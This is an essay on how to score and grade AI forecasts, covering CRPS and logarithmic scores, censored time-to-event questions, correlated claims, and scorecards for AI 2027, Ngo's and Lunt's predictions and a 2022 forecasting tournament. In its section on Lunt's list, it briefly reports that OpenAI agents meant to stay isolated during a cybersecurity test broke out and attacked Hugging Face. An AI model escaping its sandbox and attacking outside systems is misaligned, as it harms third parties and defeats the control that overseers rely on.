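In this formula, s runs over every possible value of the quantity, and F(s) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of s or less. The term 1{s ≥ y} is 1 if s is at least the actual result y, and 0 otherwise. For each s, the squared term is the Brier score for the claim "the result will be s or less", and the integral adds up these scores over all values of s. The total is proper because each of these scores is proper.

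Suppose a third forecaster, Finn, gave equal chances to FrontierMath scores of 40%, 60% and 80%, and the outcome is 94%. Below 40, Finn gave no probability to a result that low, which was correct, so the penalty is zero. Finn's probability is 1/3 from 40 to 60, 2/3 from 60 to 80, and 1 from 80 up to the outcome at 94, when it should have been 0 throughout. The CRPS is

20 × (1/3)² + 20 × (2/3)² + 14 × 1² ≈ 2.2 + 8.9 + 14 = 25.1

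If a forecaster gives only one number, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it can be used to compare distributions with point forecasts. Someone who said only 60% would score 34, so Finn did better by allowing for 80%. If the outcome had been exactly 60%, Finn would have scored 4.4 and the point forecaster 0.

The logarithmic score also works for distributions. It uses the forecaster's probability density at the outcome, which is roughly the probability per unit right around it. Unlike the CRPS, it gives no credit for a near miss. If the outcome is 94%, a forecaster who put nearly all their probability on 85% to 90% gets the same logarithmic score as one who put nearly all of it on 5% to 10%, provided both gave the same density to 94%.

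Statisticians disagree about whether that is a flaw. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo's view that only the probability close to the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for credit based on distance from the true value. The atmospheric scientists seem to have the better case for AI benchmarks, because someone who expected 88% would have made almost the same plans as someone who expected 94%. The logarithmic score can also be gamed when outcomes can take only certain values, as on a test with a fixed number of problems. Entrants in a 2005 forecasting challenge could improve their scores by concentrating density on the exact values that were possible.

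### When the event hasn't happened yet

Forecasts of when something will happen are especially hard to score because, at any given time, some of the events haven't happened yet. Grading only the forecasts whose events have happened, and leaving the rest for later, favours people who predict early dates.

In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulate 10,000 products that eventually break. Two forecasters have the same information. One gives the correct probabilities, given that information, for when each product will fail, while the other predicts failure too early. After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. If a grader scores only those, the forecaster who predicts too early gets the better (lower) average CRPS, 0.237 against 0.315. The products that have already failed are mostly the ones that failed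 early, so a bias towards early dates improves the score.

The same thing would happen with a list of AI milestones. At the end of 2027, a grader who looked only at the milestones AI had reached would tend to favour whoever expected everything soonest, because that person would lose no points for the milestones that were late.

A related problem is that claims with a deadline can come true at any time before it but can fail only when it passes. If an author makes 20 claims with a deadline of the end of 2028, each with a 50% chance, about 10 should come true. If half of those do so by the end of 2026, the author can expect five successes and no failures at that point, even though only half of all the claims are likely to come true. The simplest remedy is to group claims by deadline and score each group, including its early successes, only after the deadline has passed.

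If readers don't want to wait, they can score the probability that the forecaster put on "not yet". Let τ be the date of the check. If the event happened before τ, the logarithmic penalty is the usual −ln of the density at the date it happened. If it didn't, the penalty is

−ln(1 − F(τ))

where F(τ) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by τ. Take three invented people who forecast AGI in April 2025. All have lognormal distributions with a sigma of 0.8 but different medians. A judge checks at the end of 2027.

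| Median | Probability given to "not yet" | Penalty if AGI has not arrived | Penalty if it arrived in mid-June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 35% | 1.06 | 1.49 |
| April 2029 | 68% | 0.39 | 1.76 |
| April 2040 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.36 |

If AGI hasn't arrived, the person with the earliest median loses points immediately, before anyone knows the true date. The person who said 2040 is ahead, but their lead is small compared with what they would have lost if AGI had arrived in June.

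For the CRPS, the corresponding method adds up the Brier scores for every date up to τ. In the simulation, Taggart and colleagues scored all the products this way at six months, and the correct forecaster won by 0.232 to 0.275. The cutoff should be the same for every forecast, whether or not the event has happened. An earlier formula from medical statistics applied the cutoff only to events that hadn't happened, and it again ranked the too-early forecaster first.

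A grader can also score medians and ranges early, by replacing any date after the check, in the forecast or the outcome, with the date of the check. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, a median of April 2027 is already wrong by nine months. Medians of 2029 and 2040 both have an error of zero so far, which is fair because nothing has happened yet to separate them. Means can't be graded this way. Two people can agree on the probability for every date up to the end of 2027 and still have very different means because they disagree about the 2050s, and no event before 2028 can show which of them is right.

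A forecaster who thinks that AGI may never arrive causes no trouble here, because "never" simply counts towards "not yet".

A forecaster who leads at an early check can still fall behind later. Another of Taggart and colleagues' forecasters knew a lot about each product but predicted that failure would come later than it did, while a rival knew less but was unbiased. The first forecaster was ahead when the check came at six months, but the rival was ahead at twelve. For the same reason, the most accurate AI forecaster as of 2027 may not be the most accurate as of 2032.

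The method gets more complicated if questions stop at different times, for example because an organiser cancels some of them. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, give versions of the main scores for this case. They assume that, given what the forecasters know about a question, when it stops is unrelated to when the event would have happened. That assumption can easily fail for AI. If METR stopped publishing time horizons because models had become too good for its tasks, the questions would end just as the predicted events were about to happen, and scoring them all as "not yet" would unfairly reward forecasts of slow progress.

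### How little a few settled claims reveal

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scoreboard of prominent AI predictions, listed 11 claims in September 2026. Five had been settled and one had come true, which the site gives as a 20% success rate. But even if the five were independent and typical of their kind, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

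Twenty claims are better than five, though still not many. Suppose that someone gives 70% to each of 20 independent claims and is perfectly calibrated. The share that comes true will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/20) ≈ 0.10

where p is the probability and n is the number of claims. That is 10 percentage points, so it would be unremarkable for anything from 10 to 18 of the 20 to come true. A grader couldn't distinguish this forecaster from one whose "70%" claims really come true 55% or 85% of the time.

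Claims about AI usually aren't independent, though. If every pair of claims has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the share that comes true has n² parts, one for each pair of claims including each claim paired with itself. The n self-pairs contribute p(1 − p) each and the other n(n − 1) contribute ρp(1 − p) each. Dividing the total by n² gives

variance = (p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 claims and a correlation of 0.3, the last bracket is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 20 claims therefore carry as much information as about three independent ones (20/6.7), and the standard error rises from 10 points to about 26. A calibrated forecaster could easily see 9 of the 20 claims come true, or all of them.

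If two 70% claims have a correlation of 0.3, the chance of one coming true is 79% if the other does and 49% if it doesn't. Two claims about the next generation of AI models could easily be more closely linked than that.

Adding more claims of the same kind hardly helps. As n grows, the number of equivalent independent claims approaches 1/ρ, which is 3.3 when ρ is 0.3. A thousand predictions about benchmark scores at the end of 2028 would still leave a standard error of 25 points. Claims that depend on different things, such as chip exports, court rulings and how many people use AI at work, would help more, as would claims that come due in different years.

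Comparing two people on the same claims removes only some of the luck. Suppose that the right probability for each of 20 independent claims is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 80%. The second is overconfident, and their expected Brier score is worse by 0.01. But the second forecaster still has a 24% chance of winning, which happens if 16 or more of the claims come true, and an 18% chance of tying, which happens if exactly 15 do. The expected gap would be twice its standard error only with about 340 independent claims.

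Forecasting tournaments can get close to 340 questions by asking about the near future. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a 2026 contest for AI forecasters in which the organisers scored 297 questions, all of which they had expected to settle within a four-month period. ForecastBench, which also tests AI models on forecasting, needs about 50 days of predictions to estimate a model's performance reliably, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). A person who publishes ten claims about AI at a time, and waits two and a half years for each batch to settle, would need 85 years to reach 340.

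## Grading unhedged claims and scenarios against events

Most public predictions about AI come without a probability, so a grader has to guess how sure the author was before computing a Brier score. Many graders instead mark each claim as a hit, a partial hit or a miss.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The success rate depends on how much credit a partial gets.

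| A partial counts as | All 69 predictions | The ten made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A miss | 48% | 20% |
| Half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| A hit | 67% | 70% |

The 2025 predictions are the worst set of all if partials count as misses, but slightly better than average if they count as hits.

The authors call a prediction partial if its direction was right but it failed a specific condition. The event may have been smaller than predicted, a number may have fallen just short of the threshold, or the trend may have come through a different company, as happened with a prediction about Apple and AI that runs on people's own devices. A partial prediction like that one is good enough for a reader who wants to know where the technology is going, but not for one who bought Apple shares. A grader who publishes all three counts lets readers decide whether partial is good enough for them.

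Many of the missed predictions were too early. One prediction from 2018 was that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. Its authors marked it as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. The grade is fair because the prediction had a deadline, but it doesn't distinguish an event that came three years late from one that never happened.

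### Allowing for difficulty

A success rate of 48% could be excellent or poor, depending on how likely the events seemed beforehand. The State of AI Report points out that an author could score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen.

One remedy is to compare the results with the probabilities a cautious reader would have given at the time. If that reader had given the 69 predictions an average chance of 25%, they would have expected about 17 hits, and 33 would be impressive. If the average were 60%, they would have expected about 41, and the choice of events would look worse than chance. The grader should collect these probabilities before the outcomes are known, since people easily convince themselves afterwards that they saw something coming.

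Treating every unhedged claim as 100% certain would hide this kind of skill. If partly correct predictions count as misses, the 69 predictions would get a Brier score of 0.52, much worse than the 0.25 for assigning 50% to every prediction. The score would be the same however easy or hard the events were to predict.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) uses a rougher method to account for difficulty. It grades an essay describing each year from 2022 to 2026, which Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The grader found 35 claims about the first three years and rated each from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. A claim that was already common knowledge got a difficulty of 1, one that matched expert consensus got 2, and one that no trend supported got 5. Each claim's score is its correctness multiplied by its difficulty.

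On this scale, a correct statement of expert consensus gets 4 points and a near miss on something nobody else foresaw gets 5. An author can therefore do well by being bold, since a claim of difficulty 5 needs only a 40% chance of being right to match a consensus claim that is certain to be right. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. An earlier study using the same scale gave the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov 2.50, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

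How difficult a prediction seems also depends on who is judging it. Kokotajlo later recalled that people at OpenAI and Anthropic had thought in 2021 that the essay seemed about right. Its predictions may have been close to the consensus among a few hundred insiders, even if they looked prescient to the public.

### Verdicts on "What 2026 Looks Like"

The grader judged 19 of the 35 claims totally correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 totally wrong. Accuracy fell as the claims looked further ahead, with 7 of 9 totally correct for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023, and 7 of 16 for 2024. Claims about technology seemed to be more accurate than claims about society.

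The later verdicts are similar. In Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo goes through the essay with an interviewer. He had correctly predicted that AI assistants would take off in 2026, and that AI systems would give better answers by writing notes to themselves and checking each other's work. But he wrongly expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps, and companies to train AI agents using video games. He was also too optimistic about new chip factories, though he said his chip predictions weren't quantitative enough to judge how wrong they were.

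Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", then listed exceptions. Two were events that happened earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted in his essay. The US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025.

Two outside readers still reached opposite verdicts on one of the essay's predictions. The essay said that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024, and the word "substantially" allows both verdicts. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists this among the most impressive predictions. Collier counts it among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed.

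The first of these graders spent about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition. The grader also tried using OpenAI's o3-mini, an AI model, without web access. On the 0-to-2 scale for correctness, the model's scores differed from the human ones by 0.75 on average. The model also graded whether a prediction about 2030 had come true, although 2030 had not yet arrived.

### The pace-of-progress multiplier

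A scenario contains a whole path of dated events, so a grader can measure how quickly the world is moving along it:

pace-of-progress multiplier = time the scenario allowed for a change ÷ time the change really took

A multiplier of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are taking twice as long. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading AI company reached $500 billion in June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, which gives a multiplier of roughly 0.4. This is close to the 44% that Lifland mentioned in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

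If the world hasn't yet reached the predicted level, the grader can compare the actual gain with the gain predicted by the same date. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests AI on fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the actual gain was 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted 13.

The result depends somewhat on the scale. The predicted rise from 72% to 85% would have cut the failure rate from 28% to 15%, but AI cut it only to 25.5%. If each halving of the failure rate counts as equal progress, AI had made 15% of the predicted gain. The choice of scale matters more for quantities that grow exponentially, such as revenue, where a grader should usually compare growth rates instead of dollars.

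A multiplier can also be used to update the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

This calculation assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole story. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* is two stories, with fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous jump. If the first part is running at 75% of the predicted pace, that is some evidence about when the jump would begin, but hardly any about whether it will happen.

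### The grading of AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that overall progress on the scenario's quantitative measures through the end of 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
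| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Growth from a starting point that the team later judged too high | 17% of the predicted pace |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The 17% reflects a revised starting estimate. *AI 2027* included an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. METR then published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the *AI 2027* team decided its starting estimate had been too high. By the end of 2025, the team's estimate of the speed-up was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

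Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario predicted the speed-up would rise from 1.3 to 1.5 times during 2025, and it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The gain was as large as predicted, but a grader who measures from the scenario's starting point of 1.3 will find no progress. The forecasters were wrong about the present, but the multiplier makes them look wrong about the rate of change.

Second Thoughts had argued that this speed-up was the most important part of the forecast and cited the 17% as a sign that the scenario was far off track. The blogger added corrections after Kokotajlo and Lifland explained the problem with the starting point. The underlying point is still good, because the overall 65% includes measures, such as data centre construction, that are weak evidence of what AI can do, while the whole plot of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up its own development.

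The result for METR time horizons depended on what counted as the prediction. The *AI 2027* team measured the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. That length was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model behind *AI 2027*, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on an erroneous graph the team had shared. The lower number is the right one for grading the forecast that readers saw.

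The average depended on the weights, too. Seven of the AI Futures Project's 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For example, if the seven computing predictions were all exactly on pace and the other eight, in three categories, were all at 50%, the average over predictions would be 73%, but the average over the four categories would be 63%.

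The team preferred the category average because it was less sure about how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power than about how much computing power there would be. That reason is sensible, and the choice is unlikely to have been self-serving because it made the scenario look worse.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace. Some were easy, and they acknowledged this about a long passage on how companies train AI, which was already true when they published it. They put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was more like zero to two months. They also predicted no more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", but it was unclear whether this counted, because users had partly prompted it.

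### Later revisions to the grade

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note estimating the pace at about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

Progress sped up on some measures. Lifland said in the spring that valuations, which had been running at 44% of the predicted pace, were about on trend, and that revenue had moved further ahead. But the August figure isn't directly comparable with the February one, because the team also changed the list of predictions. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had missed badly, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also began estimating the research speed-up separately for public models and for models used inside companies.

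Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but a record of forecasting accuracy should keep them, because a missed prediction about mid-2025 is still a miss in 2026.

The worst result in August was for public awareness of AI, where the survey the team had chosen showed no progress. The team suspected that the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader replied that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, so the survey deserved more trust than their impression. Someone else argued that AI doesn't become more capable when people notice it, and suggested leaving public awareness out of the estimate of how fast AI was progressing, which would also have raised the multiplier.

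The team thought the scenario's account of early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate, but that its account of mid-2026 was much less so. China's government hadn't visibly merged the country's AI projects, and the leading American companies hadn't reached the level of security described in the scenario.

Outside graders sometimes matched the same event to different parts of *AI 2027*. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws without being specifically trained to find them. FutureSearch (2026), a group that had contributed to the scenario, matched this to a line in the "Late 2025" section about a model that becomes a good hacker because it has learned to code, which made the event a few months late. An independent tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario matched it to a more advanced model that the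 story places in early 2027, which made it almost a year early.

### Ngo's list for the end of 2025

Ngo's 2023 predictions in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* are harder to grade because most have no number or named measure. The verdicts below use only what people knew on 31 December 2025.

| Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI has human-level awareness of what it is and how its actions affect the world | Can't be judged | No agreed test compared AI with people |
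| AI beats any one person at writing effective plans across many fields | Can't be judged | It would take a large comparison of how the plans worked out |
| AI does better than most peer reviewers | Can't be judged | Ngo didn't say what makes a review better |
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, though not the most complex | Hit | Coding agents could build and publish simple web apps |
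| AI beats anyone at any computer task an office worker can do in 10 minutes | Miss | The best score on OSWorld's simple computer tasks was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI |
| AI writes award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books | Can't be judged | Ngo didn't say which awards count or who decides what is publishable |
| AI generates coherent five-minute films | Partial | Leading video models made clips of under a minute, which people joined together |
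| AI passes the 2023 tests of whether it can copy itself and survive on its own | Can't be judged | Testers had moved on to newer tests |
| 5% of American adults report repeated romantic or sexual chats with AI, and 1% a strong attachment | Can't be judged | It needs a survey that asks about both in these terms |
| AI systems cooperate without having been trained together | Can't be judged | Developers disclosed too little about training |
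| The best people still write better novels | Hit | AI novels were not close to the best human ones |
| The best people are still better at following a plan for several days | Hit | The longest 50% METR time horizons were a few hours |
| The best people are still better at scientific breakthroughs, though AI has proved at least one new theorem | Hit | Both parts were true |
| The best people are still better at typical manual work | Hit | Robots were far behind |

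That makes five hits, one partial hit, one miss and seven items that can't be judged. Some verdicts are debatable. A strict grader might reject the hit for apps, because a person usually had to set up the accounts the AI used to publish the apps.

Leaving out the seven items that can't be judged gives a success rate of 71%, or 79% with half credit for the film. But four of the five hits were predictions that people would still be better than AI at something. Of the ten predictions about what AI would do or how people would use it, only one was a clear hit. The 71% is therefore weak evidence of how well Ngo foresaw new abilities. The seven omitted items can't be judged more because of their wording than because of anything about AI.

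Ngo's prediction about scientific breakthroughs was for the end of 2025, and it was still right then. By December 2026, AI had proved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so a grader looking back from that date might wrongly mark Ngo as too sceptical.

### A sceptic's list for the end of 2027

Taylor Gordon Lunt, a programmer, thought the timeline in *AI 2027* was far too fast. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) published about 20 claims, hoping to be proved right by Christmas 2027. Most are predictions that something will not happen, mainly because Lunt expected large language models to plateau. In Lunt's view, they would plateau because they were good at recall and step-by-step logic but very bad at the unconscious connections behind clever jokes and scientific discoveries.

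Lunt's claim that AI still wouldn't be able to "generate important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident" has already failed. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In December, a team of Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, another well-known problem in number theory, as Radar Digital (December 2026) reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...*. Neither proof was an accident. Both also count against Lunt's reason for expecting a plateau, unless the systems that found them work very differently from the language models of 2025.

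Lunt's prediction that "nothing particularly scary happens" has probably failed as well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Lunt could reply that this wasn't scary enough, because the prediction sets no threshold for "scary".

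Lunt predicted that at the end of 2027, people would broadly acknowledge a plateau. That is false so far. Todd concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, but opinion has another year to change.

Other claims are disputed:

- **AI won't substantially speed up software projects.** In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median estimate of the speed-up for programmers at leading AI companies was 2 times. An Anthropic staff survey had given 4 times, and a METR study 1.04 to 1.2. MIT Sloan (September 2026), in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, described research in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.
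- **AI won't be meaningfully improving itself.** Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt (October 2026), *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International (November 2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

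Lunt's claim that AI won't have fully automated AI research still holds. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the same Decrypt article. The claim that no safety team will bring back an older model for safety reasons, as one does in *AI 2027*, also still holds. OpenAI came fairly close in September when it shelved a new model that had done badly in alignment tests, but it hadn't released that model yet.

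The list is a weak test of Lunt against *AI 2027*, because Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, replied that he agreed with most of it in the median case. He too had seen *AI 2027* as a fast scenario. He picked out the few claims to which he gave less than 50%. He thought AI might already be able to tell novel, funny jokes, but he agreed with Lunt about scientific breakthroughs, the claim that has failed most clearly.

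Even if most of Lunt's other claims hold until the end of 2027, that won't show that Lunt was a better forecaster than Kokotajlo. A grader would have to look at the claims the two disagreed about, or at longer-range predictions. When Kokotajlo asked for a median date for a superhuman coder, Lunt said 2050, but called the answer so uncertain that it was essentially worthless.

### Why interim scorecards mislead

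A claim that something will happen by a deadline can be proved right early but proved wrong only at the deadline. The reverse is true of a claim that it won't happen. An interim scorecard therefore treats optimists and sceptics differently even when they are equally good forecasters.

Suppose an optimist predicts that ten events will happen by the end of 2027, and a sceptic predicts that none of them will. Each event has a 50% chance of happening by the deadline and a 25% chance of happening by the halfway point. Halfway through, two or three have probably happened.

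| Halfway through, on average | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that have come true | 2.5 | 0 |
| Claims that have failed | 0 | 2.5 |
| Success rate among settled claims | 100% | 0% |
| Share of all claims that match the world so far | 25% | 75% |
| Expected success rate at the deadline | 50% | 50% |

The same events make the sceptic look hopeless if we score only settled claims, but far ahead if we ask which list describes the world today.

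Two of the 20 claims on Lunt's list have failed so far and almost none have succeeded, but most are still unresolved, so the failures are better compared with the number expected than with the number of successes. If Lunt was about 90% sure of each claim, about two should fail by the end of 2027. Two failures with a year to go is somewhat worse than that, but not by enough to prove much.

Some trackers avoid the problem by adding verdicts such as "on track" and "behind". The tracker of 53 predictions from *AI 2027* rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track. Only 14 of those were confirmed, and the other 13 were the grader's own forecasts.

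The two-year scorecards of *Situational Awareness* show that such verdicts can change quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay in June 2024 and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In March 2026, a reviewer named AI revenue as the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the highest estimate was $60 billion. A reader objected that this judgment was too early, since it was not yet April. By July, according to Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion.

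That doesn't settle the matter, because it isn't clear that the two companies' revenue should be added together. But the reviewer declared a miss before the deadline, even though the quantity was growing several-fold a year.

Another scorecard, from mid-2026, judged three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The three on track were about AI's ability at knowledge work, progress in computing power and algorithms, and investment, which had exceeded the essay's forecast. The two open predictions were AGI by 2027 and a US government project to build it.

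The grader marked wrong the prediction that freely available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret methods, because Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best private ones. The grader interpreted the essay as a careful reader would have in 2024, not in the way that was easiest to defend later. A commenter replied that the best private models were still clearly ahead, and the grader admitted that "fade" and "no lasting lead" were different claims.

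This grader also wrote down in advance that the verdict would go back to "open" if the gap grew to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Readers can then tell whether a later change of verdict comes from the evidence or from the grader changing their mind.

### Who grades, and which predictions

Authors who grade their own predictions know best what they meant, but they also gain the most from a generous verdict. The State of AI Report tells readers to be suspicious of its partial verdicts, and it publishes a reason for every verdict so that readers can object. This matters most for the 2025 predictions, half of which were graded partial.

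The grading of *AI 2027* doesn't look generous on the whole. The authors used the lower average as their headline, and said in an AI Futures Project comment thread that they had arguably been too harsh about the research speed-up. But they also chose the measures, the weights and, in August, which predictions to drop. Such choices can affect the result even when each verdict is scrupulous. It would help to fix the list of predictions and their weights when the scenario is published.

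An outside grader has less reason to be lenient than the forecaster but may misunderstand the claim. The blogger jessicata grades other people's AI predictions every year. Of the 11 predictions graded for 2025, jessicata judged one correct, one partly correct and nine false or probably false. Eight of those nine overestimated AI. The ninth, jessicata's own, underestimated progress in language models.

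One of the nine was a forecast that in 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. Its author gave it a probability of 60%, so it should get a Brier score of 0.36 rather than be graded "false" as if it were a flat assertion. AI did solve one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, about eleven months after the deadline.

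The eight overestimates don't show that people in general expected too much. jessicata warns that people who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to be the ones who think AI will soon be impressive. People who expect an uneventful year have less reason to say so.

Selection also happens later, when people choose which old predictions to revisit. "What 2026 Looks Like" attracted graders and interviewers partly because it had done well and partly because its author had become famous for another scenario. Nobody went back to grade the forgotten scenarios of 2021. If 200 people had written scenarios that year, the best one would look impressive even if every writer had been guessing.

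Ngo acknowledged a similar problem in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. Ngo published the t-AGI scale there two years after devising it, and wrote that readers should suspect a selection effect, because the scale would have stayed private if Ngo had stopped believing in it.

The best protection is to choose the predictions before anyone knows how they will turn out. Along with each year's verdicts, jessicata publishes a new collection of predictions to grade later. The 2025 collection includes predictions from company heads, researchers and anonymous accounts, with target dates from 2026 onwards. Lunt's claim about software projects is among them. The collection is a convenience sample, so it still favours people who say striking things in public, but nobody can remove the failed predictions afterwards.

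## How accurate forecasts of AI have been at this range

A forecasting tournament also fixes its questions before anyone knows the answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, included questions about AI at almost exactly this range. It collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had settled, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

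### What people expected in 2022

Three of the settled questions were about scores on AI benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The MATH and MMLU questions were about 2024, roughly two years ahead. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, just under three years after the forecasts.

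The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
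| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, the logarithmic penalty is 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts, compared with 0.7 for a forecast of 50%.

The forecasts were off partly because AI was advancing while people were making them. On 30 June 2022, the model Minerva raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50%. In their first forecasts, typically made in July, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would be above 55%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough.

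Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile in the tournament.

Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The simple rules suit such questions very well. The result doesn't extend to AI benchmarks, where "no change" would have been a very poor forecast.

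The median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend. For someone without special knowledge who wants a forecast of AI two years ahead, the tournament results favour extending the trend or taking the median of many people's forecasts over trusting one impressive person.

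The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected too much of green technology:

- Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had said $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.
- Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

Forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk from AI, so accuracy on those questions doesn't show whose views on the long-term risks to believe.

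### An earlier warning

At least one tournament participant cited a reason to expect surprises. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created MATH, had commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. Each forecast had deadlines in June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. These are the MATH results for three of those years:

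| Deadline | Horizon | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 10 months | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 22 months | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 46 months | 52% | About 97%, on a 500-problem subset |

When the forecasts came in, Steinhardt thought that 52% by 2025 was wildly fast. AI got within two points of it three years early.

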